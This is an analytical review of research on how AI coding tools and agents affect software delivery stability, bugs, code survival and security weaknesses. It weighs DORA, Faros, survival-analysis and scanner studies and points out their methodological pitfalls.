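DORA, a research programme at Google, runs an annual survey on how companies build and release software. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with 7.2% lower delivery stability. Harding and Kloster had predicted that DORA would find more failures. The estimate reflects the tools and habits of that time. Some later accounts overstate it; LeadDev, for example, wrote in 2026 that AI use "creates" the instability, although a survey can show only an association.

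DORA (2025) then added a fifth delivery metric, the rework rate, which DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief* defines as the percentage of unplanned deployments that fix bugs users can see. The invoice export would eventually count as rework, even if its first deployment had counted as a success.

Nearly 5,000 people answered DORA's 2025 survey, according to Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. To measure AI use, DORA asked how heavily people rely on AI and how often they turn to it by reflex, according to cusy's *DORA Report 2025*. AI use was associated with faster delivery, whereas a year earlier it was associated with slower delivery. It was still associated with more instability, which Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* describes as more failed changes and more rework.

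DORA's estimate compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes, one of whom uses more AI. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's conclusion that the one who uses more AI will report more instability, but also higher personal effectiveness and better results for the organisation. GitClear's list puts the estimated effect at 0.10 on instability and 0.17 on individual effectiveness. If these are standardised effects, as seems likely, a person one standard deviation higher in AI use would report a tenth of a standard deviation more instability, which is a small difference.

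Such an estimate can adjust only for differences that the survey asked about. For example, a company under pressure to release quickly might both push its developers to use AI and break its software more often. Respondents also judge their own teams' failures, and some may not know how many there were.

In May 2026 DORA published a report on the return on investment in AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a podcast episode, summarises it as saying that AI scales up the problems of organisations that lack good platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews. The report also describes productivity dipping for the first one to three months after adoption and then rising, so a company that measured only those months would underestimate AI's benefit. LeadDev says that this report, too, linked instability to AI use.

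### Incidents and bugs in the Faros data

Faros AI, which sells a platform for tracking engineering work, based *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) on records from companies' own systems instead of a survey. The records cover about two years and 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Faros measured AI use mainly by the share of a team's developers who used an AI tool each week, and compared each team's two quarters of lowest use with its two quarters of highest use. It took its data on failures from the companies' incident and bug trackers.

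| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Share of finished tasks that somebody reopened | +12.6% |

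Developers accepted 60% of AI-generated code, compared with 20% in Faros's previous report. The two reports cover different companies, and Faros attributes much of the rise to agents that apply their changes directly. Still, a manager who tracked only the acceptance rate would have seen a large improvement while recorded bugs and incidents increased.

Faros emphasises the 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, but this doesn't fit well with the other figures. If incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests by 16.2%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36% (1.579 / 1.162 ≈ 1.36). The same calculation for bugs gives 33%, close to the reported 28.7%.

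Some of the discrepancy could arise because different companies supplied the data for different measures, or because teams changed in size. It could also come from how Faros combines its teams. Suppose one team goes from one incident per thousand pull requests to five (+400%), and another goes from ten to five (−50%). The average change is +175%, but if both teams have the same number of pull requests, their combined incident rate has fallen. An increase of about a third seems a safer reading than a tripling.

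Pull requests also grew by about 51%. Since bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, bugs per changed line fell by about 15% (1.287 / 1.513 ≈ 0.85). Faros says it plans to examine whether larger pull requests explain most of the deterioration. If they do, AI-assisted code may have no more bugs per line than earlier code, but the companies would still have more bugs to deal with because they are shipping more code.

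Faros compared each team with itself, so a change of customers alone can't explain its results, as it could for GitClear's yearly averages. But AI use grew over the two years, so most teams' low-use quarters must have come before their high-use ones. Anything else that changed in between, such as growth in the number of users or more careful recording of incidents, could also have affected the results. Faros also reported only statistically significant results, which tends to leave out measures that stayed the same and exaggerate changes in the rest. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests by themselves, so the data mostly describe developers who work with AI tools, including agents, and submit the results.

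Faros reports an 861% rise in "code churn", which it defines as lines deleted divided by lines added in a quarter. The deleted lines may be many years old, so this ratio does not measure two-week churn. If a company adds 10,000 lines and deletes 1,000, the ratio is 0.1. If it does the same the next quarter but also removes an abandoned module of 8,610 lines, the ratio rises by 861% to 0.961, even though the company rewrote no more new code than before.

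Faros says its data can't distinguish such clean-ups from repairs to poor AI code. In GitClear's slides, there were 49 deleted lines for every 100 added in both 2022 and 2025. GitClear counts moved lines separately and covers other companies, but a ninefold rise across the industry should have been at least partly visible in its data.

Faros and DORA also disagree about which organisations are at risk. DORA holds that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, but Faros found the same deterioration in companies with strong engineering practices. Faros argues that surveys measure how developers feel and lag behind events. The criticism is fair, but Faros sells the alternative, and its own records depend on people logging incidents and bugs. Both sources found that failures increase with AI use, and because their weaknesses differ, this agreement is more convincing than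 either source's exact figure.

More recent data give some reason to think that companies can adapt. CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code, analysed more than 22 million automated workflows from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that the success rate of workflows on projects' main versions had recovered from a five-year low, and that developers were repairing broken versions sooner. Most teams still weren't shipping faster. A successful workflow means only that the code passed the checks its team had set up, so incidents may still have been rising. But the results suggest that some of the broken builds of early 2026 happened because teams were still getting used to the tools.

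## How long agents' code survives in open-source projects

Unlike most industry reports, studies of open-source projects can start from pull requests marked as an agent's work and follow the merged code through the project's later history. Several groups did this with agents' code from 2025 and got different results. One found that agents' lines last longer than human lines, another found that they don't last as long, and Xia and Miller found no significant difference. A re-analysis from November 2026 shows how much the result depends on the method.

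### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, such as a patient's relapse. For code, it usually covers the time from a line's merge, which researchers call its birth, to its first change. Statisticians call a line censored if it is still unmodified when the study ends.

Suppose a study follows ten lines, and developers change two of them on day 10. Three others came from a late pull request, so the study ends for them on day 30, while they are still intact. On day 50 developers change one of the remaining five. The Kaplan-Meier estimate multiplies the shares that came through each round of changes:

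8/10 × 4/5 = 64%

Counting the three late lines as permanent survivors would give 70%, and leaving them out would give 57%. A survival curve plots this estimate over time, starting at 100% and dropping whenever somebody changes a line.

Researchers usually estimate the hazard ratio between two groups with Cox regression. Suppose 300 lines written by agents and 100 written by humans are still unmodified in a project, and the next commit changes one of the 400. If all lines are equally likely to change, the chance that it is an agent's line is 75%. If the hazard ratio is 0.83, an agent's line is only 0.83 times as likely to change as a human's, and the chance falls to 249/349, or 71%. Cox regression applies this calculation to every change and finds the ratio that best fits the whole sequence.

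Pooling lines from different projects can reverse the comparison between agents and humans. For example, developers might soon change 50% of human lines and 45% of agents' lines in a busy project, but only 10% and 8% in a quiet one. Agents' lines last longer in both projects. But if agents wrote 900 lines in the busy project and 100 in the quiet one, while humans wrote 100 and 900, developers would change 41% of agents' lines overall and only 14% of human lines.

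### 648,959 lines in 215 repositories

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tested what they call the "disposable code hypothesis", the idea that projects merge agents' code quickly and soon rewrite it. GitClear's churn figures prompted this idea. From the AIDev dataset they chose 215 repositories with signs of real engineering, such as published releases and at least two contributors. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, so every line had at least five months to change.

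The study left out third-party libraries and generated files, which made up about a third of humans' lines but less than 4% of agents' lines. When a project rebuilds such a file, every line can change at once, so these changes reveal little about how people maintain the code they write.

For each remaining line they modelled the hazard, the rate at which lines that have lasted until time t are changing:

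h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × agent + β₂ × log(1 + lines added) + β₃ × log(1 + files changed))

Each repository has its own baseline hazard h₀(t), so the model compares agents' lines only with human lines from the same project. "Agent" is 1 for an agent's line and 0 for a human line, so the hazard ratio between them is exp(β₁). The last two terms adjust for the size of the pull request.

Rahman and colleagues also had to decide how much weight to give each line. They explain the problem with an imaginary repository that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, and nobody changes them. If every line has equal weight, 91% of the human code changed (10,000 of 10,990 lines), which makes it look short-lived, but the figure drops to 1% if every pull request has equal weight. Their main analysis gives pull requests equal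 weight because they wanted to describe a typical contribution.

The paper divides the agents into two groups. Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are "supervised assistants", which work on tasks that a developer starts and reviews. Devin is the only agent in the second group because its maker offers it mainly as an autonomous engineer that takes on whole tasks. The table gives hazard ratios relative to human code, with 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes 1, the difference from human code isn't statistically significant.

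| Group | Each pull request counts once | Each line counts once | Each pull request counts once, merged since 16 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) | 0.91 (0.69–1.20) | 0.70 (0.57–0.84) |
| Supervised assistants | 0.76 (0.65–0.87) | 0.80 (0.60–1.07) | 0.73 (0.58–0.92) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) | 1.06 (0.65–1.71) | 0.61 (0.44–0.84) |

In the main analysis, a line written by a supervised assistant was 24% less likely to change at any given moment than a human line in the same project. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of the lines from all agents and 34.5% of human lines. The supervised assistants' advantage came from Codex and Copilot, whose lines changed at 0.69 and 0.75 times the human rate. The ratios for Cursor and Claude Code were well above 1, but they are based on only 44 and 31 pull requests and are too uncertain to interpret.

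When every line counts equally, none of the differences is significant. A few huge pull requests then dominate the result, and one contributed 41.6% of Devin's lines. The interval for all agents, 0.69 to 1.20, is too wide to show that the groups are equal.

The advantage took time to appear. The hazard ratio for all agents was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. A company that looked only at two-week churn would have found no difference. Over the first 90 days, agents' lines stayed unmodified for an average of 0.8 days longer than human lines, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

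Differences in merge dates may explain part of the late advantage. The median merge date was 18 June 2025 for supervised assistants' pull requests and 9 April for human ones, so code from the two groups reaches the same age at different points in a project's life. When Rahman and colleagues compared only pull requests from the same repository and month, the ratio for supervised assistants was 0.96. That estimate is imprecise because both kinds of pull request rarely appeared in the same repository and month. The last column of the table suggests that dates affect Devin's result too, although it includes only 133 of Devin's pull requests.

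The kind of file explains another part of the difference. Test code tends to stay unmodified for longer, and it made up 35.6% of the supervised assistants' lines but only 24.1% of human lines. Adjusting for test files and for each file's recent history moved the overall ratio from 0.83 to 0.88. The type of task explained little, since supervised assistants still had a ratio of 0.77 within the same repository and task type.

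The study also covers only code that reviewers accepted. People had made substantive changes in 71 of the 325 merged agent pull requests that Rahman and colleagues audited, so human repairs before the merge may explain some of the code's durability. The 136 pull requests in the analysis that the audit attributed wholly to agents had a ratio of 0.89, but this sample is too small to distinguish that ratio from either 0.83 or 1.

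### The evidence that agents' code lasts less long

Popescu, Gros and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026). They collected 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, made by people and five agents: Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules. Their survival results are based on a much smaller sample of 1,560 commits for each agent and 1,560 for humans, all from merged pull requests.

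The researchers took the first commit of each pull request, because it shows the agent's work before review. For Copilot they took the second, since the first is usually an empty placeholder. They then checked whether the added lines were still there after three days, one week and three weeks. At every interval, human commits were more likely than any agent's to have kept all their added lines, but only about half of the human commits had done so after three days.

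The differences are statistically significant but small, with a Cliff's delta between −0.05 and −0.14. A delta of −0.14 means that if you pick one agent commit and one human commit at random, the human commit scores higher 14 percentage points more often than the agent commit does.

Requiring every line to survive also puts large commits at a disadvantage. If each line had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, a 60-line change (the median human pull request in the study) would survive whole 94% of the time, and a 376-line change (the median for Claude Code) 69% of the time. The true effect is smaller because real lines tend to change together. Size also can't explain everything, because Codex made smaller changes than the other agents and still did worse than humans.

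Measured survival also depends on the starting point. Popescu and colleagues appear to measure from the commit instead of the merge, which would count revisions during review against the code. *Will It Survive?* measures from the merge, after those revisions. That could be why so few of the commits in the first study stayed intact for even three days, while about nine in ten merged lines in the second lasted two weeks.

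The two studies also tracked code for different lengths of time, and Popescu and colleagues' three weeks were too short to show the late advantage that Rahman and colleagues found. Popescu and colleagues compared code from different projects. They balanced their sample by number of stars, but an agent's commit and a human's could still come from projects with very different practices.

The study also measured churn, the share of changed lines that later commits added or modified in the same files. Churn was higher for agents, especially Claude Code. This measure counts newly written lines, so it will be high in a file that is growing fast.

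Pham and Ghaleb also found that agents' code is shorter-lived than humans'. In AIDev, later commits removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had introduced and 4.10% of those that humans had introduced. The median age at removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for humans'. In one case, an agent added a function in a documentation change, and another pull request removed it two days later.

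Pham and Ghaleb report that, across all repositories, a later pull request modified 14.4% of the new files from agents and 3.4% of those from humans. Their dataset may skew this comparison. In *Will It Survive?*, more than 80% of the files in both groups changed again. New files may behave differently, but the gap between the two studies is so large that Pham and Ghaleb could probably detect only later changes included in their dataset. That dataset has five times as many pull requests from agents as from humans, and agents' work is often concentrated in certain projects, so an agent's file would have more chances to appear in a later pull request.

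### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues went back to their own data to see how much such choices affect the result, and identified nine. Researchers must choose how to follow a line through later commits, which files to leave out, and whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests. They must also decide what counts as a modification, how to infer its purpose, and how to identify whoever made it. The remaining choices are whether to compare code across or within repositories, how long to follow the code, and how to calculate the uncertainty.

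They then ran every combination their data allowed of the choices that affect a survival estimate. This gave 44 analyses for supervised assistants and 44 for Devin, half of them across repositories and half within repositories. They repeated all of them under three ways of calculating uncertainty. Each cell in the table gives the number of analyses in which agents' lines lasted significantly longer than human lines, showed no significant difference, or lasted a significantly shorter time.

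| Agents and comparison | Every line independent | Grouped by pull request | Grouped by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Supervised, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 20 / 1 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

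For supervised assistants, 42 of the 44 hazard ratios are below 1. The two exceptions both used the unreliable method of tracking lines by their line number. To check whether so many favourable results could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the agent and human labels among the pull requests 500 times and reran the analysis each time. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many ratios below 1.

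Most of this advantage comes from Copilot, whose lines had a ratio of 0.65 (0.46–0.95) within repositories when every line counted once. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code include 1. Whether the advantage is significant also depends on which edits count as modifications. With every line counted once, the ratio for supervised assistants within repositories is 0.81 if any edit counts, which is not significantly different from 1. It falls to 0.72 and becomes significant if edits that change only names, values or formatting are excluded.

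### Why Devin's result depends on the uncertainty

A confidence interval gets narrower with more observations, provided that they are independent, which lines of code aren't. If somebody reformats a project and changes 5,000 lines in one commit, that is one decision, and it is much weaker evidence about agents than 5,000 separate decisions would be. Grouping the lines by repository, which statisticians call clustering the standard errors, allows for this.

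Across repositories, with every line counted once, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.896. The standard error of its logarithm is 0.008 if all lines are independent and 0.38 if they are grouped by repository. The 95% interval is

exp(ln 0.896 ± 1.96 × standard error)

so it runs from 0.88 to 0.91 in the first case and from about 0.43 to 1.89 in the second. The first looks like firm evidence that Devin's lines last longer. The second is compatible with their changing at less than half the rate of human lines or at nearly twice the rate.

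The same effect explains the third row of the table. When lines are treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses indicate that Devin's code survives for less time than human code. When lines are grouped by repository, only three do, and about a third of the random shuffles produced at least three such results.

The ratio is also unstable, largely because of one pull request that added 36,537 lines to pdfme, a tool for creating PDF files. Later commits changed only 4.8% of those lines. Without this pull request, the ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.42, although neither figure differs significantly from 1. The ratio is 1.19 if each pull request counts once, and 1.56, significantly above 1, if each block of consecutive lines counts once. All of these weightings are valid, but they measure different things.

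When lines are grouped by repository, none of the 22 within-repository analyses shows a difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 repositories had both. The main comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the rate of human lines, so Devin's code could last a considerably longer or shorter time than human code without this study showing it.

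### Five published methods on one dataset

Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of five other studies to the lines of code in their own dataset, as closely as the data allowed. Using Xia and Miller's method, they found no significant difference between agents and humans within repositories, as Xia and Miller had.

They could reproduce Popescu and colleagues' result only in part. Comparing across repositories, they found that these shares of lines were still unmodified after three weeks:

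| Author | Lines unmodified after three weeks |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 96.1% |
| Codex | 93.2% |
| Humans | 91.7% |
| Devin | 88.6% |
| Claude Code | 81.8% |
| Cursor | 77.2% |

In the re-run, code from Claude Code and Devin doesn't last as long as human code, which matches the original study, but code from Copilot and Codex lasts longer. (Popescu and colleagues didn't study Cursor.) When Rahman and colleagues compared only code from the same repositories, Copilot was the only agent that still differed from humans, and its lines lasted longer. The re-run counted merged lines instead of first commits, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that some of the reported gap comes from differences between projects.

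Kraishan (2026) counted follow-up commits to the most-changed file of each pull request and found less churn for some agents than for humans. The re-run gave the same result for Copilot, but no agent differed from humans once the model accounted for the repository.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2026) looked for follow-up pull requests that repaired an agent's work. Rahman and colleagues could not reproduce that measure, so they counted any modification instead. Their data contained a real case of the two-project problem described earlier. Later commits changed 51.7% of Devin's pull requests and 46.0% of human ones within 30 days, but in the 31 repositories that had both, Devin's were less likely to be changed.

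The survival data don't support the claim that projects soon remove most of the agent code they merge. Copilot's lines probably last longer than human lines in the same projects. There is too little data on Devin, Cursor and Claude Code to say whether their lines last longer or shorter than human ones. These agents are all from 2025, and even where the finding is solid, a line that lasts may be correct, unused or unexamined.

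### Who changes agents' code later

According to the re-analysis, human developers made 87.7% of the commits that first modified agents' lines. Agents made 11.4% of the commits that first modified supervised assistants' code, 14.3% for Devin's code and 3.1% for human code. Some of the human commits may contain AI-written changes, because an agent can work under a developer's account. If commits that name an agent as co-author count as agent commits, the human share falls to 83.7%.

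When an agent modified agent-written code, it was nearly always code that the same agent had written. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that modified its code, typically within three days of the merge. Copilot's changes to its own code typically came after about six weeks.

The researchers read 20 such commits by each agent. Fourteen of Devin's continued the original task or a series of similar ones, while 14 of Copilot's were later maintenance. Some of Devin's early churn therefore comes from continuing unfinished work, not from fixing a fault that someone reported. Rahman and colleagues suspect that maintainers review such follow-ups less carefully than new contributions, but they haven't tested this.

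These figures help to reconcile two earlier studies. Sawada and colleagues (2026) reported that humans do about 83% of the maintenance of files created by agents, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code makes most of the follow-up fixes. The first study counted all later commits to a file, while the second counted only repairs made within 30 days. On Devin's code, agents account for a larger share of early work (29.9% of follow-up pull requests in the first week) than of all modified lines over the whole period (5.7%), but a minority in both cases.

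### A checklist for survival studies

Rahman and colleagues end with ten recommendations and give the effect of each choice on their own data.

| Choice | Recommendation | Effect in their data |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Follow the line itself, not its line number, and report a second method | Devin's ratio was 1.29 by line and 0.99 by line number, in a sample of lines |
| Files and weighting | Remove third-party and generated files; count both by line and by pull request | With these files included, both groups' ratios fell from about 0.9 to below 0.4 |
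| Modifications | Report the types of change, and check the result with structural changes only | Supervised assistants' advantage within repositories became significant |
| Purpose of changes | Check any automatic classifier against human labels | Affects why code seems to change, not how long it lasts |
| Comparison | Compare within repositories and state the smallest detectable difference | Devin's ratio was 0.90 across repositories and 1.06 within |
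| Uncertainty | Group lines by repository and test against shuffled labels | Devin's unfavourable results across repositories fell from 15 to 3 of 22 |
| Follow-up period | State the period and which pull requests it leaves in | Requiring eight months removed 61.7% of Devin's lines and moved its ratio from 0.90 to 1.70 |
| Who makes changes | State the unit, the period and how the study identifies agents | Agents' share of later work on Devin's code ranged from 5.7% to 29.9% |
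| Time | Check whether the ratio is constant, and if not, report it by period | Supervised assistants' ratio across repositories was 1.20 in the first 30 days and 0.45 in the next 60 |
| Reporting | Publish the results of all reasonable combinations | Devin's code could appear to last longer, equally long or less long |

The eight-month requirement changed Devin's ratio by removing the more recent pull requests, including the huge one in pdfme. The ratio was practically the same (1.72) when the researchers kept only the older pull requests and stopped following them after five months, so the change is not evidence that Devin's code deteriorates with age.

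The survival results depended most on choices about files, weighting, comparison, uncertainty and follow-up. Yet of the five studies whose methods Rahman and colleagues re-ran, only Xia and Miller's reports grouping its uncertainty by repository.

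## Bugs and security weaknesses in code that was merged

Survival figures count every change the same way, whether it fixes a bug or renames a variable, so agents' code could last as long as human code and still need more bug fixes. Xia and Miller checked whether this was happening in 182 open-source projects. From May 2025 to May 2026, they tracked each new line to the first commit that changed or deleted it, then classified that commit by purpose.

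### More bug fixes within the same amount of change

Overall, agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 1.11 relative to human lines in the same projects (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the difference isn't statistically significant. For corrective maintenance alone, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12).

The table comes from a second model, which compares the share of lines that each kind of commit reaches over time.

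| Purpose of the first change | Agents' lines relative to human lines | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 1.45 | 1.02–2.07 |
| Security fix | 1.18 | 0.81–1.72 |
| Revert | 1.39 | 0.55–3.49 |
| New feature | 0.71 | 0.49–1.02 |
| Refactoring | 0.75 | 0.54–1.04 |
| Formatting | 0.48 | 0.33–0.68 |
| Build and configuration | 0.58 | 0.34–0.99 |
| Merges and releases | 0.28 | 0.16–0.51 |

In this model, a line that somebody reformats in the first week can't be counted as changed by a bug fix in the second. The agents' lines are reformatted less, so more of them remain for a bug fix to change, which raises the first figure a little. The ratio of 1.49 isn't affected, because its model stops following a line once it has changed for another reason.

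In the retention model from earlier, human and agent code can have the same retention even when bug fixes change more of the agents' lines. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had changed 2.7% of human lines and 4.0% of agents' lines. If 10% of human lines also change for unrelated reasons, retention is 0.90 × 0.973 = 87.6%. If only 8.8% of agents' lines do, retention is 0.912 × 0.96, which is also 87.6%. A company that tracked only retention would miss that bug fixes had changed about one and a half times as large a share of the agents' lines.

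At the end of the study, 75.8% of agents' lines were still unmodified, compared with 65.6% of human lines. These raw percentages don't account for agents' lines being newer on average, and they combine projects that change at very different speeds.

Xia and Miller also calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects, to see where agents' code changed soonest relative to human code. The ratio was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. By that estimate, the ratio would be about 32% higher in a project that merges 60% of its pull requests without review than in one that merges 10% without review.

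This result covers all modifications, not just bug fixes, and it is barely significant. The six project characteristics in the model together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. Still, it makes sense that review would reduce later changes, because corrections during review happen before the merge, when the clock starts. (Xia and Miller suggest that weak testing has a similar effect, but their estimate points the other way. Projects with a larger share of test files among their changes had higher ratios, though not significantly.)

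In a month-by-month analysis, a 10-percentage-point increase in agents' share of a project's code was associated with 8% higher odds that a commit in the following month was corrective. For a project where 20% of commits had been corrective, that would mean an increase to about 21.3%. The odds rose by about as much for commits by humans, so humans were doing some of the extra repair work.

### The dispute over what counts as a fix

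These results depend on knowing which commits fix bugs. Xia and Miller's software scored each commit by the files it changed and the words in its message, and a language model classified the unclear cases. One of the researchers labelled 100 commits by hand, and these labels agreed with the software's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

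Rahman and colleagues tested how much such labels matter in the re-analysis with 88 specifications. They classified 5,303 commits that had modified merged code, once with keyword rules and once with each of three language models, and compared the results with 618 hand-labelled commits. The keyword rules agreed with the hand labels at a kappa of 0.38, while the language models reached about 0.7, roughly as high as the agreement between two people.

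One commit in the data has the title "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". It restyled 128 lines that Devin had written so that they would pass an automated check. The keyword rules counted it as a bug fix because of the word "fix", although two of the three language models correctly classified it as tidying.

Rahman and colleagues used the hand labels to estimate how often the models confused one purpose with another, and corrected the totals. In the corrected totals, bug fixes made up 24.0% of the commits that modified supervised assistants' code, 24.4% of those that modified Devin's code and 23.6% of those that modified human code. When they approximated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective maintenance was 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with language models' labels, neither significantly different from 1.

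Among the 618 hand-labelled commits, the share of bug fixes was 28.1% for supervised assistants' code and 21.1% for human code. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the sample, because no such gap appeared when the language models classified, by majority vote, the thousands of commits without hand labels.

The re-analysis doesn't refute Xia and Miller. Their classifier agreed with human judgement far better than the simple keyword rules did, and the 1.37 from the better labels is close to their 1.49. The two studies also count different things. Suppose 24 of every 100 commits that modify agents' code are bug fixes, and the same is true of human code. If each fix changes five agent lines or three human lines, the fixes change 120 agent lines and 72 human ones. The share of commits can therefore be equal even when the rate per line is higher for agents.

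The labels could, however, exaggerate the difference. The keyword rules marked 46.9% of agents' modifications as bug fixes, against 33.4% of humans', but the language models' labels did not confirm this gap. Agents may write "fix" more readily in their commit messages. Agents also made close to half of the bug fixes to agents' lines in Xia and Miller's projects, so even a modest bias would matter. No one can rely on the size of the difference until it has been checked with a second classifier and a larger set of hand labels.

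### Follow-up fixes that somebody checked

Reading each suspected fix avoids many of the problems with keywords. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took merged pull requests from the AIDev dataset and, for each one, looked for later pull requests that were merged in the same project within 30 days, were tagged as fixes and changed at least one of the same files. A language model then read both pull requests and judged whether the later one repaired something the earlier one had introduced. One of the researchers checked fixes that the model had confirmed and found that 90% were real.

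| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a confirmed fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones (1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference was about 1.3 fixes per 100 merges. Fewer than one in five of the possible fixes repaired the earlier change, so a study that counted every later bug fix in the same file would mostly count fixes for other problems.

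The result is mainly about Codex and Devin. Comparing agents and humans over the same period meant leaving out pull requests merged after late May 2025. That left only four pull requests from Cursor, and none of Copilot's had a confirmed fix.

Part of the difference may also come from when people find mistakes. If a reviewer spots a mistake before the merge, the author corrects it in the same pull request and no follow-up pull request is needed. Many of Codex's pull requests merge within minutes, so people would find the same mistake after the merge and need a second pull request to fix it. The project would then have run faulty code for a while, but the agent would not have made more mistakes.

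The true rates are higher for both groups, because the method misses fixes that take longer than a month, change only other files or are part of a larger update. The comparison holds if the method misses the same share of faults for agents as for humans, but nobody has established that it does. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so the method mostly counts faults that somebody found quickly.

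Agents' pull requests that had more commits when they were merged were more likely to need a confirmed fix later. Within the same project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing one, after adjustment for the number of files. Time under review made no significant difference to those odds.

### Tracing bugs back to the commits that caused them

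Two other studies trace bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs, and their results favour agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used SZZ, a standard method that finds the commit that last changed the lines a bug fix edits and treats it as the source of the bug. In the Python projects they studied, agents' pull requests had a lower share of bug-introducing commits than human ones throughout the period. However, they identified the fixes by keywords, so the result has the same weakness as other keyword labels.

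*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) applies a simpler version to a far larger collection of more than 60 million bug-fix commits. For every bug fix by a human, the researchers checked whether an AI had written the previous commit to the same file. If AI commits caused bugs in proportion to their number, the share of fixes that followed an AI commit would be about the same as the AI share of all commits in the project. The actual share was 0.33 times that for Claude Code, and 0.38 and 0.56 times for the open-source agents OpenHands and Aider. On 357 pairs of fixes and files, this shortcut and the usual line-by-line method agreed 99% of the time on whether the bug came from an AI or a human.

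The restriction to human bug fixes matters a great deal, because agents often repair their own work. In the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, humans opened only 27.4% of the confirmed fixes to agents' code, but 89.1% of the fixes to human code. Suppose agents' code needs 1.6 times as many fixes as human code, and those shares apply. A study that counted only human fixes would then put the agents' rate at

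1.6 × 27.4 / 89.1 ≈ 0.49

times the human rate. That falls within the range of the three published ratios. The agents and projects differ between the two studies, so this calculation doesn't show that the census is wrong. It does show that such low ratios are compatible with agents causing more bugs.

### Security scanners with opposite results

Static analysis software examines code without running it and flags patterns that often cause problems, so its results don't depend on who fixes what.

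Xia and Miller ran two security scanners on the files each commit changed, before and after the change. Semgrep looks for insecure patterns in source code, and OSV-Scanner looks for third-party packages with known vulnerabilities.

| Findings per changed line | Agents relative to humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, all findings | 1.14 | 1.08–1.21 |
| Source code, severe findings | 1.51 | 1.33–1.70 |
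| Packages, all findings | 1.10 | 1.06–1.15 |
| Packages, severe findings | 1.15 | 1.08–1.23 |

This is the strongest part of their case, because biased commit labels can't have produced it. But scanners raise false alarms, and a severe finding is not necessarily exploitable.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study covers pull requests from five agents and from humans between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the added lines for eight kinds of security smell, which are patterns that may indicate a weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Most of the difference came from passwords and similar credentials (0.9% against 2.2%) and from code that runs text as a program (0.2% against 0.8%).

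Kraishan's main figure is the share of pull requests with at least one smell, while Xia and Miller count findings per changed line. When Kraishan calculated smells per line, the differences between each agent and humans were negligible. The studies also use different rules, and Kraishan's eight patterns would miss many of the weaknesses that a full scanner covers.

The result probably also depends on the mix of agents. Codex wrote 59% of the agents' pull requests that Kraishan analysed, and only 2.5% of Codex's contained a smell. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, about twice the human rate, although its median pull request was more than nine times as large as the human one. A dataset with less Codex and more Claude Code could therefore reverse the result. The present evidence doesn't establish whether agents in general write more or less secure code than people.

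### Half as many reverts for Codex

Kraishan also looked for reverts within 90 days of the merge and found them for 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests and 11.5% of human ones. Devin's rate, 14.5%, was significantly higher than the human rate. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) did not differ significantly from the human rate.

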